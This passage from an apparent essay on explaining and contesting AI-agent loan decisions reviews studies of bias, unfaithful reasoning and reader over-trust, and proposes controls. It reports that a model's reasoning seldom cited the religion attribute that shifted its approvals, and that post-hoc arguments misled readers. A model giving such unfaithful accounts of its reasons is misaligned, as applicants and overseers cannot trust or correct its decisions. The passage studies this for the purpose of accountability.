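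Hidden bias is a harder problem for the argument. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models act as loan officers on 2,500 invented applications. They wrote pairs of applications that differed in one attribute, compared the decisions, and used another model to check whether the reasoning text cited that attribute as a reason. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence linked them to a minority religion. The reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

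In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model rejected one because of its debt-to-income ratio and approved the other because the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Either decision could seem justified on its own. The difference is about 90 approvals in 2,500 applications, which nobody would find by reviewing the decisions one at a time. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair, and some of their generated applications combined unlikely details. But the experiment undermines the premise that facts and a rule settle whether a decision is correct, because they may allow two opposite answers.

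The lender's 43% limit leaves no such room, so a hidden preference of this kind can't affect its decision stage. But such a preference could affect which record the agent chooses, so the lender still needs the re-run test with different names.

The argument therefore holds for an individual customer who wants a wrong decision corrected, but it doesn't cover what the firm owes everyone else. The firm also has to find out which steps cause errors and whether irrelevant attributes change its decisions. Much of that causal account is about people. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* argues that accountability requires an account of how different human decision-makers contributed to the outcome. At the lender, people chose a search that accepts only a name and set validation to run on a timer. In The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026),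 Raymond Chan of the HKMA says it will never accept a bank's excuse that a machine caused a problem with its internal controls.

### How explanations affect readers

An accurate explanation can still fail if readers don't notice what is wrong with the decision. The largest experiment on this question in lending comes from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), although its findings are the researchers' own views. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to judge five loan decisions by an algorithm, three of which were wrong. Participants saw the applicant's true details and one of four explanations, and earned money for correct answers.

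The simplest explanation listed all the data available to the algorithm and the source of each item. Others listed the factors the algorithm used and how much each mattered, and one of these also gave the exact decision rule. The table compares three of the four explanations.

| Error in the loan decision | All the data | Factors used, with data | Factors used, with data and exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
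| The algorithm had a wrong fact about the applicant | 92% noticed | 95% | 93% |
| It relied too much on one factor | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| It left out a relevant factor, such as a high income | 51% | 36% | 31% |

More detail about the algorithm made people worse at noticing that its logic was flawed, but more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision. Of those who saw only the data, 72% felt able to do so, and the figure was 4 to 6 percentage points higher in the other groups. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether the rule is good, but their experiment wasn't designed to test this. Every group received some explanation, so the results don't show whether any explanation was better than none.

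More than nine in ten people noticed a wrong fact when they could compare it with the true one, which is the most relevant result for the loan applicant. Her letter puts 2,000 beside 1,200 so that she can make that comparison. We can't tell from the FCA experiment how many people would notice the income error from "Income: 4,000", because that figure looks right.

People do much worse when they can't check the facts. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with a model's answers. The graduates were in five groups of 25, and each judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

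| What readers saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| A later argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Later arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that reasoning text makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right from wrong. People who saw the reasoning text accepted more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones. People who saw the summary also did better than the first group on both measures. The two-sided explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 points, but with about 100 such judgments in each group, the 95% interval is roughly 14 points either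 way, so the idea deserves a larger test.

In one study, readers rated a one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning text. But a different model had written that argument after the answer existed. A customer's satisfaction with an explanation is therefore poor evidence that the explanation is faithful.

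Omissions are especially hard to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one model-written moral judgment about an image and a short scenario. The researchers had inserted errors into many of the texts. Readers reported an error in 69.0% of the texts that contradicted themselves and 66.3% of those that contained an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those that left out a necessary step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the texts that had none. The loan agent's sentence about the matching name also leaves out a step.

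Readers also reported errors in more of the cautiously worded texts (50.4%) than the confidently worded ones (40.5%), although they trusted the two about equally. Moral judgments differ from loan decisions, but this result gives the lender a reason to leave "clearly" and "without doubt" out of its letters.

A firm could use a model to check an explanation for omissions before sending it, but the results depend heavily on the instructions. When Park and colleagues asked models only whether a text contained an error, the models found 31% of the omissions. When they described the possible types of error, the models found 79%, and the false alarm rate stayed at 20%.

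*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports evidence more favourable to explanations. In its study, 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about whether to trust someone, with and without a model's explanations. The explanations improved their accuracy by about 29% and raised their confidence by about 25%. One would expect this gain if the explanations were mostly right, but a refused applicant needs an explanation that also helps her when the firm is wrong.

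### A test of whether the customer can contest the decision

Noticing an error helps the applicant only if someone at the lender can act on it. Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas, proposed a test for this in a personal submission to the HKMA on 16 November 2026. The HKMA had published a discussion paper on agents in banking, which sets out preliminary views and creates no obligations.

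Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable* summarizes a three-part test. The customer must be able to identify an important ground for the agent's action, investigate it by a practical route, and get a reasoned answer from someone with the power to act on what the customer finds.

Thornhill applies the test to an invented customer, Mei Lau, who earns HK$24,000 a month in salary and HK$6,000 from a continuing contract. The loan requires a monthly income of HK$30,000. In one version, the agent mistakes the contract payments for transfers between her own accounts and leaves them out. The refusal notice names the excluded category, so she can object. An employee then corrects the mistake using ordinary records, without anyone having to explain the model.

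In the other version, the agent correctly applies a rule that excludes contracts the client can end on less than 90 days' notice. Mei accepts the calculation but wants to know why the rule counts the payments as zero. The employee doesn't know and won't present a guess as the bank's reason, so the refusal stands and her objection remains unresolved. The difference between how a rule was applied and why it exists also matters in the loan case. After the lender has corrected the figures, an applicant at 45% could still ask why the limit is 43%, and she couldn't find the reason in any log of the agent's actions.

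The lender's original notice, which gave "excessive obligations" as the reason, would probably fail the first part of the test. The later letter should pass, since it states the figures and names an employee who can change the decision. But the test helps only customers who object, so it would miss wrong approvals and any bias that appears only across many cases. Thornhill reports no study with participants and no measured costs, so nobody yet knows how well the test works in practice.

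### Making the reason known in advance

The lender would have less to explain if it left fewer choices to the model. If a fixed rule selects the credit record, the lender knows the reason for the choice in advance, but it loses some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive. In The Business Times' *The next phase of innovation in banking*, Nimish Panchmatia of the Singapore bank DBS describes a move away from automation "where rules execute known steps" towards AI that can plan and use tools. The measures below return to fixed rules at a few chosen points.

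An ordinary program can match records by a fixed rule, accepting a credit record only if the name and date of birth both match the application. The reason for choosing a record is then always the same. But the program will reject the right record if someone has mistyped the date or the applicant has changed her name, whereas an agent might have worked out that the record was hers. If this happened in 1% of 20,000 applications, employees would have to match 200 by hand.

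With typed units, the income field takes an amount and a period, such as "4,000" and "month", and the software multiplies by 12. This makes the field's meaning clear, although the model can still pick the wrong period. Some people's pay won't fit any listed period, so a fruit picker who earns everything in four months needs either a new category or an employee's judgment.

When tools are limited by stage, the harness offers the tool for entering figures only during intake, and validation starts only when the figures are complete. This makes late entries impossible, so nobody has to explain them. But the agent can't correct a mistake it notices later without sending the application back to intake. A single missing payslip could also hold up an application that a timer would have moved forward.

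The lender can have an employee approve certain actions at set points, and can then ask that person for a reason. The time this takes depends on where the lender puts the approvals. Spending ten minutes on each of the 600 applications with more than one matching name would take 100 hours. Spending one minute on every tool call would take about 3,300 hours if each of the 20,000 applications involves ten calls. Hong Kong's securities regulator considers human review of every intermediate step unrealistic, according to The Standard's *SFC to offer additional guidance on agentic AI adoption* (2026).

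Approval also works only if the employee sees the two dates of birth. An employee who sees only the ratio and the limit can do only the narrow check that Belton and colleagues think may distract people from deeper errors.

Fixed rules can be unfair too. A program that requires an exact spelling will reject more records for people whose names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. But the lender can read that rule, count the people it affects and change it without working out why a model made a choice.
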